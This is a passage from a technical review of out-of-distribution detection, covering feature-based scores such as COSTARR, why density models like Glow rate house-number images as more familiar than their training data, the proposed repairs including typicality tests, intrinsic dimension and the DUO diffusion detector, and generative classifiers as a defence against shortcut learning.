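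Li and colleagues report even worse figures for a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same threshold, the model accepted at least 82% of pairs made up of a question and an encyclopedia sentence, which belong to a different task. It also accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from a dataset of image captions, but this result is less relevant because that dataset uses the same three labels, so the model may well have been able to answer correctly.

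### Do richer features help?

The improvement from auxiliary classes suggests that training on more varied data could help, and larger pretrained networks do detect more unfamiliar images. Detectors using logit-based scores from a ResNet-50 accepted 77% to 82% of the images in ImageNet-OOD as familiar. With the largest DINOv2 network, they accepted 45% to 56%. But the oracle's error on that network's features was still over 5%, and the best of six ordinary detectors did much worse than the oracle. Li and colleagues conclude that increasing scale adds useful features for such images only very slowly.

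Part of the benefit of pretraining may also come from having already seen the foreign objects. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that performance on ImageNet-OOD jumped among those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come, while accuracy on the familiar classes hardly differed. Developers who can predict which foreign objects will occur therefore have a good reason to include them in pretraining. The result is weaker evidence that the network would recognise objects missing from both datasets as foreign.

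Rich pretrained features also do not replace features learned for the task. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, a detector using DINOv2 without fine-tuning had an average FPR@95 of 0.9% for images from other domains, but 79.7% for new classes within the same domain. It easily told a satellite image from a handwritten digit, but often failed to tell a new type of land use from the known ones. A two-stage detector, which used DINOv2 to reject other domains and a fine-tuned ResNet-50 to look for new classes, had rates of 2.5% for other domains and 64.3% for new classes, so new classes remained hard to detect.

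*Beyond the Class Subspace* describes a way to get some of this benefit from a single network. During training, the network learns to predict the labels and to reproduce the part of DINOv2's features that does not help separate the classes. DINOv2 is not needed after training. The method lowered the FPR@95 of three distance-based detectors on other domains by 11 to 13 percentage points, with no loss of classification accuracy.

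### Using what the last layer suppresses

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) try to recover information that a trained classifier has but does not use. Their attenuation hypothesis starts from the last layer, where a feature that matters for one class often has a weight near zero for another. An unexpected value of that feature therefore hardly changes the second class's logit.

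Suppose the weights for "cat" are 2, 0.05 and 0.05, and a typical cat has features of 4, 1 and 0. Its logit is 8.05. A foreign object with features of 4, 1 and 8 has a logit of 8.45, so by this measure it looks slightly more familiar than the typical cat, even though its third feature is far from the typical value of 0.

COSTARR computes its score in four steps:

1. Multiply each feature by its weight for the predicted class, without adding up the products.
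2. Join the original features and the products into one long vector.
3. Compare the direction of this vector with the average vector for the class, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply the similarity by the maximum logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

If the typical cat is also the class average, its similarity is 1 and the foreign object's is 0.87, so the third feature now counts against the object. In a real ImageNet network, the average logit for one class was 8.96 on familiar images and 8.14 on the foreign images most confidently assigned to it. The average COSTARR scores for the same two groups were 0.65 and 0.37.

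Rabinowitz and colleagues tested the COSTARR score on five ImageNet networks, using a measure that combines accuracy on familiar images with correct rejection of foreign ones. COSTARR had the best result for every network on each of the four main foreign datasets, but its lead varied. On the hand-checked NINCO images, it reached 0.788 for the Hiera-H network, compared with 0.744 for the maximum softmax probability. For another network, it beat the best earlier method by only 0.756 to 0.755.

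The paper's ablations make it less clear that the suppressed information is responsible for the gain. They repeat the NINCO test with parts of the score removed, using a related measure that does not depend on one threshold. For Hiera-H, the full score reached 0.812, the version with only the original features 0.809, the version with only the weighted products 0.807, and the maximum softmax probability 0.760. Most of the gain for this network therefore seems to come from comparing an image with a class average, whichever features are used. For a ResNet-50, the original features mattered much more, scoring 0.681 alone compared with 0.365 for the products alone.

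Yang, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage for text in *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP*. They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 to sort scientific abstracts into 132 subject areas and used abstracts from 44 other areas as unfamiliar inputs. On the combined measure, COSTARR scored 0.319 with BERT and 0.303 with GPT-2, while the maximum softmax probability scored 0.320 with both. All four scores are poor, and both models are small and old, so the test does not rule out a benefit for stronger language models.

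COSTARR can use only features that the network computes. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, look for novelty in the input as well as in the features. They use a type of network whose entire computation for a given image can be written as a single set of weights on the pixels. If these weights line up poorly with the image, much of the image played no part in the network's output, which Sivaprasad and Fritz count as evidence of novelty. They add this evidence to an ordinary familiarity score based on the distance to the nearest training examples in feature space.

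They tested this on anomaly detection, where the network learns one normal class and has to flag everything else. Compared with the best earlier familiarity-based method, the AUROC rose from 0.894 to 0.911 when the anomalies came from a closely related class, and from 0.864 to 0.893 on defects in manufactured products. It fell from 0.908 to 0.905 on car models. A method that compares small patches of the image scored 0.991 on the product defects but only 0.672 on the closely related classes. Unexplained pixels also don't always mean that the object is unfamiliar, since a familiar cat in an unusual room could produce them too.

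## Density models as detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A classifier learns features that distinguish its classes, so a detector that relies on those features can miss an object that resembles nothing in the training data. A density model avoids this limitation in principle, because maximum likelihood training rewards it for describing the whole input, including details such as backgrounds that may not help distinguish the classes.

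In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed using a density model to protect a neural network from unfamiliar inputs. Developers fit p(x) to the training inputs, and the system declines to predict if the density of a new input is below some threshold. The network was trained on few examples in regions of low density, so its answers there are unreliable. Smyth's antenna monitor applied a density model to two features at about the same time, but nobody could yet fit an accurate density to photographs. By the late 2010s, deep generative models could produce realistic small images, and several kinds could also compute or approximate the likelihood of a given image, so researchers could test Bishop's proposal on photographs.

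### House numbers that score as more familiar than the training images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, ran this test with Glow, a type of model called a normalizing flow. A flow uses a reversible function to convert an image x into an equally long list of numbers, z = f(x). Training adjusts f so that z follows a simple distribution, usually a standard normal, as closely as possible. The likelihood of an image is then

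log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where the second term accounts for how much f stretches or compresses the space around x.

They trained one model on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles and another on small grey pictures of clothing. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure therefore means a higher likelihood. SVHN is the collection of house-number photographs.

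| Training data | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| Clothing | Clothing, new images | 2.958 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |

The model's average log-likelihood is higher for house numbers than for new CIFAR-10 photographs, the kind of image it was trained on. The gap is 1.075 bits for each of an image's 3,072 values, or about 3,300 bits for the whole image, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 10⁹⁹⁴. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.083 for this pair of datasets, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

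Nalisnick and colleagues also saw this pattern in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the preceding ones, and in a variational autoencoder, which generates images from a short hidden code. It was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers. The model trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a high likelihood, but its samples never look like them.

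House numbers had the higher likelihood even in a version of Glow that stretches space equally for all images, so differences in the stretching term are not needed to produce this result. The term had seemed responsible because it was higher for house numbers in the original model, while log p(z) was slightly lower, as it should be for unfamiliar images. When a model stretches space equally for all images, the difference in likelihood depends on the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density.

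Unfamiliar inputs can have a higher average log-likelihood than familiar ones because they vary less. In an example where each input is a single measurement, familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which the model has learned perfectly. Unfamiliar values have the same mean but a variance of 0.01, so they lie close to the peak of the model's density. Their average log-likelihood is −0.924, compared with −1.419 for familiar values.

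Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain such cases by splitting the average into two parts:

average log p(x) = −(entropy of the inputs) − (divergence of the inputs from the model)

Entropy measures how varied the inputs are, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly the model describes them. Their sum is the average negative log-likelihood. The familiar values in the example have an entropy of 1.419 and a divergence of zero, so their sum is 1.419. The foreign values have a divergence of 1.808 but an entropy of −0.884, so their sum is only 0.924. Inputs that vary little can therefore have a higher average log-likelihood than familiar ones, even when the model describes them poorly.

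### Correcting for backgrounds and simple images

Ren and colleagues (2019) attribute the misleading likelihoods to backgrounds. Much of a digit image is black, for example, and a model that predicts black pixels well gives the image a high likelihood whatever it shows. They train a second model on randomly altered copies of the training images, which keep general background statistics but lose much of the content. The detector uses the likelihood ratio, log p(x) − log p_background(x). If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels. Serrà and colleagues point out that this condition is hard to meet, and that the method requires choosing how much to alter the images and how strongly to penalize the second model's weights.

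Their own, broader explanation is that simpler images receive higher likelihoods. They scored 12 image collections with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and found the highest likelihoods for images of a single colour and the lowest for random noise. In a controlled experiment, they averaged the pixels of noise images over larger and larger blocks. The likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler, although none of them resembled a CIFAR-10 photograph. Across all the collections, the correlation between likelihood and file size after lossless compression was stronger than −0.9.

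The repair subtracts the compressed size L(x), also in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

If a familiar photograph takes 3.5 bits per value under the model and 4.5 under the compressor, its score is the difference, −1.0. A house number that takes 2.4 and 2.6 bits scores −0.2, so it is rated less familiar even though its likelihood under the model is higher. The score is again a likelihood ratio, with the compressor serving as a general model of all images. The specialised model should save more bits over the compressor on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones.

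With Glow, this raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950, and on handwritten digits from 0.001 to 1.000. It helped much less when the foreign images were photographs of other objects. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow, and only from 0.526 to 0.535 with a version of PixelCNN. Even 0.736 overstates how well the method detects foreign images, because Serrà and colleagues compared them with the model's training images. New CIFAR-10 photographs, which should be indistinguishable from the training images, had an AUROC of 0.618.

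### A shell 55 units from the peak

In many dimensions, the point with the highest density can be very unlike any sample. Take a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, and suppose its centre stands for a uniformly grey image. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squared values that average 1, so nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about √3,072 ≈ 55 units away. The density at the centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than in the shell, but samples practically never land near the grey image because the region around it has so little volume.

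Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected that house numbers are in a similar position. They proposed checking whether inputs belong to the model's typical set, where −log p(x) is close to its average value, the entropy H. For a batch of M inputs, the test computes

| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |

and flags the batch if the result exceeds a threshold. They estimated H from the training images and set the threshold so that about 99% of familiar batches would pass. Unlike Bishop's rule, this test also flags likelihoods that are too high.

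The test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all batches of ten when Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, with false alarms for 1% of familiar batches. But when Glow was trained on ImageNet, the test flagged just 2% of two-image batches from CIFAR-10 and 74% of batches of 25. When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even when each contained 150 images. Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same distribution of likelihoods as faces, so no test that uses only the likelihood could have separated them.

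A classifier usually has to decide about one image at a time, so it cannot average over a batch of foreign images. On a benchmark that scores individual images, *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) lists an AUROC of 0.714 for the typicality test on CIFAR-10 when the foreign images are house numbers, and 0.469 when they are faces. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same distinction between typical and high-density regions but uses a different test. It transforms the training images into sequences that look like white noise, and flags any input that still has a visible pattern after the same transformation.

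The typical set also may not be the right set to check. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, give the example of a long series of tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The typical set consists of sequences with about 75% heads, so it excludes the all-heads sequence, even though that is the most likely single sequence. Replacing one of the typical sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. The typical set is therefore not the only small set that contains nearly all the probability.

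Li and colleagues make a similar point about the normal distribution. Its samples lie at a predictable distance from the centre, and the average of each sample's coordinates is predictably close to zero. A point whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 is at the right distance, but its average is 55 standard deviations too high. The centre has an average of exactly zero but is at the wrong distance. Whether either point counts as unusual therefore depends on which property one chooses to check.

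### High density in a very small volume

Typical sets explain how a model can avoid generating its likeliest images, but not why those images include house numbers. One reason is the way flows process images. Each of Glow's coupling layers leaves half of its input values unchanged and uses them to rescale and shift the other half. In a photograph, a value is easiest to predict from its neighbours. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that flows rely heavily on such correlations between nearby pixels. These correlations are not specific to pictures of animals and vehicles, and they are even stronger in smooth pictures of house numbers.

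This explanation suggests changing the network. Modifying a flow's coupling layers to push it towards learning the content of the image improves detection, and so does replacing Glow's convolutional layers with fully connected ones. Zhang and colleagues note that both changes lower the likelihood the model assigns to familiar images, so developers who select models by likelihood would reject these changes.

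Kamkari and colleagues also explain geometrically how density can be high where probability is low. Probability is roughly density times volume, so a very thin region can have an enormous density and still contain almost no probability. They illustrate this with a three-dimensional model that combines a thin sheet, for the familiar data, with a thin line, for the foreign data. For example, the sheet might have a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third, and the line a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two. If the line holds only 0.1% of the probability, so that on average one sample in a thousand comes from it, the density at its centre is still about ten times that at the centre of the sheet.

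The sheet's intrinsic dimension is two and the line's is one. For an image, the local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways to change it slightly without leaving the region of high density. Simple images tend to have a lower intrinsic dimension, which would explain why the problem arises with house numbers under a CIFAR-10 model but not with CIFAR-10 images under a house-number model. If the foreign images were more complex and still had high density, they would also fill a large volume, so their total probability would be high and the model would generate them.

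To estimate this dimension for a flow, Kamkari and colleagues count the directions in which a small change to z noticeably changes the image. They then accept an input as familiar only if both its likelihood and its intrinsic dimension are high. They compared this rule with other repairs on the same flows, which gave these AUROCs:

| Score | CIFAR-10 model, SVHN foreign | CIFAR-10 model, faces foreign | SVHN model, CIFAR-10 foreign | SVHN model, faces foreign |
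|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 | 0.099 |
| Complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 | 0.639 |
| Likelihood and intrinsic dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 | 0.996 |

The last two columns show cases where the plain likelihood already works, which researchers had often left out of their comparisons. In these cases, the older repairs do considerably worse than the plain likelihood. Someone who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar inputs to expect therefore can't tell whether to apply the repairs.

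The combined rule avoids this problem, but the comparison favours it somewhat. The rule has two thresholds, and its AUROC is calculated using the best pair at each false-alarm rate. Finding that pair requires foreign examples, which a deployed detector would not have. The AUROC of 0.655 on faces is also low, given that nobody would confuse faces with animals and vehicles.

### Is the model simply wrong?

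Zhang and colleagues argue that models trained on CIFAR-10 assign high likelihoods to house numbers because of estimation error, not because house numbers are likely under the true distribution. Their premise is that even an infinite supply of CIFAR-10 photographs would presumably never include a picture from SVHN. The true density of house numbers would then be zero, and a perfect model would detect every one. They acknowledge that nobody can test this premise, but it is a natural one for images with such different content.

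A density model can make foreign images likelier than familiar ones through an error too small to notice in any other way. In one example, there are a million possible familiar images, all equally likely, and a model wrongly moves 0.01% of the probability to 100 foreign images. The model then makes each foreign image slightly likelier than each familiar one, but the average log-likelihood of familiar images falls by only 0.0001, and only one sample in 10,000 is foreign. If the model moved 1% instead, each foreign image would be about 100 times likelier than each familiar one, and the model would still look excellent by the usual standards.

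Errors of this kind also arise when a model is too simple for the data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives an example in which the best-fitting normal distribution has a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1, so its density is highest at 0, a value that is highly atypical of the data. This happens, for instance, when the data form two tight clusters around −1 and +1. Developers rarely discover such errors because they compare models only by the likelihood they assign to held-out familiar data.

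Density models may not need more capacity to detect unfamiliar images. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of PixelCNN to assign lower density to certain foreign images and found that the likelihood of familiar images could remain high. Networks of this type can therefore represent a better solution, but ordinary maximum likelihood training does not find it. Zhang and colleagues also reinterpret the success of the typicality test. If a model wrongly gives some foreign images a very high likelihood, flagging unusually high values corrects for that error, whether or not typical sets are relevant.

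Kamkari and colleagues object that poor fit cannot be the whole explanation, because their flows gave foreign images higher likelihoods than images the flows had generated, and a model fits its own samples perfectly. But foreign images also get higher likelihoods than almost all of the model's own samples in the example with a million images, since those samples are nearly all familiar images. In both accounts, the model places a high density on a small set of images where the true density is close to zero. The accounts differ mainly in whether they call such a model a poor fit.

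Even a perfect density model could not detect every kind of foreign input. Zhang and colleagues prove that for practically any score computed from a single input, some foreign distribution produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the familiar one. For example, one can move every sample from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution onto the diagonal without changing its distance from the centre, so that (0.2, 1.4) becomes (1, 1). The moved samples all lie on one line, unlike the originals, but their densities under the original distribution are unchanged, so the AUROC is 0.5. A claim that a detector works is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which foreign inputs the detector is meant to detect.

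### Densities change with the scale of measurement

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) raised an objection that applies to correct density models too. A density is probability per unit of volume, so measuring the same inputs on a different scale changes it. Consider squares whose side lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Measured by side length, a square with a side of 0.1 and one with a side of 0.9 have the same density. Measured by area, the small square has nine times the density of the large one, because small squares are crowded into a narrow range of areas. Neither side length nor area is the more correct scale.

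Images also have many equivalent descriptions. For example, one can store brightness on a linear or a logarithmic scale and convert between them without losing information. Le Lan and Dinh showed that a suitable change of coordinates can put the densities in any order, as long as they are all positive. Which images fall below a threshold on p(x) therefore depends partly on how the images are encoded.

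Zhang and colleagues reply that inputs with zero density keep zero density under any such change, so foreign inputs that the true distribution excludes cannot rank above familiar ones. This protects an ideal detector, but the models in use give foreign images a density above zero. Zhang and colleagues mention that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns a positive density to every image in CelebA, so its ranking of those images is open to the objection.

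### The ratio that p(x) leaves out

Li and colleagues argue that p(x) answers a different question from the one a detector needs to answer. The probability that an input is foreign depends, by Bayes' rule, on the ratio

p(x|OOD) / p(x),

where p(x|OOD) is the density of x among foreign inputs. A low p(x) raises the ratio only if p(x|OOD) is not even lower. The ratio also avoids the problem with coordinates, since a change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor. But computing it requires some model of the foreign inputs, which developers can learn from examples of outliers if they have any.

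In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and foreign values follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The ratio of the foreign density to the familiar density increases with the value, so the best detector scores larger values as more likely to be foreign, and its AUROC is 0.921. A detector based on a correct model of the familiar density gives higher scores to values further from 0 in either direction. It therefore wrongly flags very negative values, which are almost certainly familiar, and its AUROC is 0.855.

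A model with the right variance but a mean of −3 fits the familiar data badly, yet it detects foreign values better than the correct model does. Its AUROC is 0.921, because it ranks nearly all values in the right order. As its mean moves further towards minus infinity, the fit becomes arbitrarily bad and detection approaches the best possible. This advantage depends on where the foreign values lie. If their mean were −2 instead, the model centred on −3 would have an AUROC of only 0.08, while the correct model would still have 0.855.

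Similar conflicts occur with real images. Li and colleagues trained flows of various sizes on CelebA and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows that fit worst detected poorly, but beyond a certain point the AUROC fell as the likelihood of new faces improved. Zhang and colleagues constructed a comparable case by treating a trained Glow model as the true source of the familiar images and training a second model on 40,000 of its samples. When faces were the unfamiliar images, the true density had an AUROC of 0.96, while the second model, a less accurate estimate of that density, had an AUROC of 0.98.

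Zhang and colleagues show that a wrong model can detect foreign inputs better than the true density only if those inputs could also come from the familiar distribution, which they consider implausible for datasets like CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Li and colleagues instead see the conflict as a reason not to rely on density at all. The disagreement matters less for current models because they give foreign images a positive density either way. A better average fit to familiar images therefore does not guarantee better detection.

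### Densities of learned features

Some of these difficulties come from modelling every pixel. Li and colleagues imagine a collection of animal photographs, half of dogs from 1,000 breeds and half of cats from 10 breeds. Each dog breed is then about a hundredth as common as each cat breed, so a model that represents breeds will score almost any dog as far more unusual than any cat. This difference is irrelevant to someone who wants to detect other animals, and a model that only distinguished dogs from cats would be more useful. One way to get a coarser model like this is to fit the density to the features of a trained network, which discard much of the detail.

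Researchers had already found that local patterns affect flows less if another network first converts the images into features that represent their content. In 2025 Li and colleagues tested the density model behind the Mahalanobis distance on the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They replaced its estimated covariance matrix step by step with the identity matrix, which treats all features as independent and equally variable. The likelihood of familiar images fell, as expected, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose with every step.

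With the identity matrix, the score depends on the ordinary distance to the class means. Directions in which familiar features hardly vary no longer get extra weight, and the new classes evidently did not differ in those directions. Using features removes the irrelevant influence of individual pixels, but p(x|OOD) is still unknown. It also makes the score depend on the training classes again, at least when the features come from a classifier, and density models were meant to avoid that dependence.

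### Diffusion models and reconstruction error

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise in small steps. We can compute a likelihood from it, but this likelihood has the same flaw as in flows. Kamkari and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.064 for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. Adding their estimate of the intrinsic dimension raised the AUROC to 0.944.

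Many detectors use the model's reconstruction error instead. They add noise to the input, use the model to remove it, and measure the squared difference between the result and the original. This assumes that a model trained only on familiar images will restore those best, which Li and colleagues found is often untrue. A large diffusion model trained on ImageNet accurately restored photographs of textures that were not in its training data, and its denoising error failed badly at detecting them. The error was reasonably good at detecting photographs of plants and animals from outside ImageNet's classes.

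Javid and colleagues worked out when the error ranks foreign images as more familiar. They consider an ideal denoiser, which outputs the average of all the familiar images that could have produced the noisy input, weighted by their probability. For a given amount of noise,

error(foreign) − error(familiar) = [V(foreign) − V(familiar)] + M.

V is the error an ideal denoiser leaves on the kind of image it was made for, so it measures how hard those images are to restore. M is the average squared difference between the two denoisers' outputs on noisy foreign images. It measures the error added by using the wrong denoiser and is never negative. The ranking reverses when V is lower for foreign images than for familiar ones by more than M.

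The earlier example, with a variance of 1 for familiar values and 0.01 for foreign ones, shows how this can happen. If the noise has a variance of 1, the ideal denoiser for familiar values halves every noisy value, which leaves an average squared error of 0.5. A denoiser built for the foreign values would have an error of only 0.010, because it can predict values close to zero. Applying the familiar denoiser to the foreign values instead adds 0.243, for a total error of 0.253. This is about half the error on the familiar values, even though the denoiser is optimal for them.

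Javid and colleagues estimated both parts for models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The added error from using the wrong denoiser offset only 18% to 51% of the house numbers' advantage, so their error stayed below that of the CIFAR images. This reversal applies to plain squared error. DDPM-OOD, which restores images from many noise levels and also compares them using a separate pretrained network, separates CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.944.

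### Measuring how the denoiser responds to small changes

Javid and colleagues propose DUO, a detector that adds a second signal to the reconstruction error. They motivate this signal with an example in which familiar data lie on two parallel sheets and foreign data lie halfway between them. In one dimension, the familiar values could be −1 and +1 and the foreign value 0. Heavy noise hides which familiar value an input started from, so the denoiser predicts something near 0. That prediction is almost right for the foreign value but wrong by about 1 for both familiar ones.

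But the prediction is also most sensitive at 0, where a small shift either way changes which familiar value is more plausible. An ideal denoiser's sensitivity, the rate at which its output changes with its input, is proportional to the remaining uncertainty about the original, by an identity from statistics. In the model with two sheets, this uncertainty is higher on average for foreign inputs at every noise level, even when their reconstruction error is lower.

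DUO measures sensitivity inside the network, because later layers can weaken the signal before it reaches the output. It scores an image as follows:

1. Add noise to the image and run the denoiser, recording the reconstruction error.
2. Shift the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and record how one intermediate layer responds.
3. Add up the strength of the response along its three dominant directions, and average over several noise levels.
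4. Put the error and the sensitivity on a common scale, using familiar images, and take a weighted sum.

DUO can be set up without unfamiliar images. Javid and colleagues choose the layer using rotated and flipped familiar images as substitutes, and they set the weights from familiar images alone. They compared DUO with 12 other detectors on every pairing of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. The table shows some of the AUROCs for DUO and for EigenScore, which measures uncertainty at the denoiser's output and was the best earlier method on average.

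| Familiar images | Foreign images | DDPM-OOD | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | | 0.817 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

DUO is also faster than EigenScore, taking 0.28 seconds per image compared with 9.48 on the same graphics processor. On larger images of 64×64 pixels, with ImageNet as the familiar data and house numbers and textures as the unfamiliar data, DUO's average AUROC was 0.882, compared with 0.732 for EigenScore.

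The pair that started the discussion, CIFAR-10 and house numbers, is thus close to solved. Results on other pairs vary more. With DUO, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100 barely distinguishes faces from its training classes, while DiffPath, a method that follows the path an image takes as the model turns it into noise, reaches 0.887 on the same pair. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, DUO's 0.876 is about the same as the 0.880 that plain softmax confidence achieved in OpenOOD on a group of similar photographs. DUO needs no labels, but it requires training a diffusion model on the familiar images and running the network 197 times for each new image, whereas softmax confidence requires no computation beyond the prediction itself.

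## Generative classifiers

A generative classifier uses densities to choose a label, so researchers can test both its accuracy and its ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. Recent interest centres on accuracy, because a model that has to describe the whole input may rely less on a convenient cue that stops working when conditions change.

### One score per class

Developers fit a model of p(x|y) to labelled inputs. To classify a new input x, they compute log p(x|y) for every class y, add log p(y), and choose the class with the largest sum.

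For text, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, by Alexander Li, Ananya Kumar and Deepak Pathak, puts a class token before the first word, so that the network conditions its prediction of every later token on the class. Suppose a system sorts comments into toxic and harmless, and 10% are toxic. One comment has a log-likelihood of −250.0 after the "toxic" token and −251.5 after the "harmless" token, so the words alone favour "toxic" by odds of about 4.5 to 1. Adding the log priors, −2.3 and −0.1, gives −252.3 and −251.6, so the classifier predicts "harmless" with a probability of 67%.

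Diffusion models do not give log p(x|y) in a single pass. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, use the denoising error in its place. Their method, Diffusion Classifier, has four steps:

1. Pick a noise level at random and add random noise to the image.
2. For each class, let the network predict the noise from the noisy image and the name or number of the class.
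3. Record the squared difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise.
4. Repeat with fresh noise, average the errors for each class, and choose the class with the lowest average.

The method uses the average error in place of −log p(x|y) because a weighted version of that average bounds the likelihood. Dropping the weights raises accuracy on ImageNet from 74.0% to 79.1%.

The classifier must test every class with the same noise samples. Suppose the errors for a photograph of a Great Pyrenees are 0.409 for the correct breed and 0.412 for "Samoyed" with one noise sample, and 0.651 and 0.655 with another. The correct breed has the lower error both times, but the gap between the breeds is much smaller than the difference of about 0.24 between the two samples. Comparing the correct breed under the second sample with "Samoyed" under the first would therefore give the wrong answer.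 Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that when the classes did not share noise samples, even thousands of samples could not separate them reliably.

### 100,000 passes for one photograph

With 1,000 classes and 100 noise samples per class, a diffusion classifier runs its network 100,000 times to label one image, while a discriminative classifier runs once. Pruning unlikely classes early reduces the difference. For a dataset with 37 breeds of cats and dogs, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues tested every breed with 25 samples, then gave the best five another 225 samples each. This reduced the number of passes from 9,250 to 2,050, which took about 18 seconds per image. A single ImageNet photograph still took about 1,000 seconds with Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model. A task with two classes needs only 200 passes at 100 samples per class.

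An autoregressive image model needs fewer passes than a diffusion classifier. It converts the image into a sequence of tokens, as a language model does with text, and gives the likelihood under one class in one pass. Its accuracy depends heavily on the order of the tokens. Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, trained a model to predict the tokens in any order. It labelled 67.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly with one random order and 76.9% with scores averaged over 20 orders. Using 20 orders takes 20,000 passes for 1,000 classes, but it was still up to 25 times faster than a diffusion classifier.

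### Shortcuts and fading gradients

Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere. The Waterbirds dataset tests for this with pictures of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the training set, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a network can classify most images correctly from the background alone.

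Cross-entropy encourages the network to stop there, because its corrections shrink as the predicted probability approaches the correct answer. Suppose 95 of 100 training pictures have the usual background, and the network already gives the right label a probability of 99% on all 95. The difference from the correct answer has shrunk from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.01. A feature that responds to webbed feet would help with these pictures too, but they now correct its weights only a fiftieth as strongly. The other five pictures still produce large corrections, but a large network can fit them by memorising their details, and it then mislabels a new duck on a lawn.

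A generative classifier can't reduce its loss this way, because the feet affect the likelihood of the picture whether or not the background is enough to predict the label. Li, Kumar and Pathak measured gradient sizes while training both kinds of network on online comments. In the discriminative network, the gradient from comments that fit the shortcut soon vanished, while the gradient from the exceptions started high and then decayed. In the generative network, both groups kept producing gradients of similar size. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since much of a generative gradient comes from predicting words that are irrelevant to the label.

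### Five datasets with shifted test data

Li, Kumar and Pathak compared the two approaches on Waterbirds and four other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to predict whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, and few of the men do. Camelyon has tissue images from several hospitals, and the test images come from a hospital absent from training. FMoW has satellite images, and the test images come from a later period than the training images. In CivilComments, the task is to predict whether a comment is toxic, and mentions of demographic groups are a misleading cue. For all but Camelyon, the shifted accuracy is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subset where the classifier does worst, such as blond men in CelebA.

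The discriminative baselines were residual networks for images and a transformer encoder for text. Besides standard training, the comparison included three methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. Two give more weight to examples that are hard for a first network, and the third samples equally from every class. All classifiers started from random weights, and the researchers chose settings using only accuracy on familiar data, since developers rarely know which distribution shift to expect.

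| Dataset | Standard, familiar | Standard, shifted | Best anti-shortcut method, shifted | Generative, familiar | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
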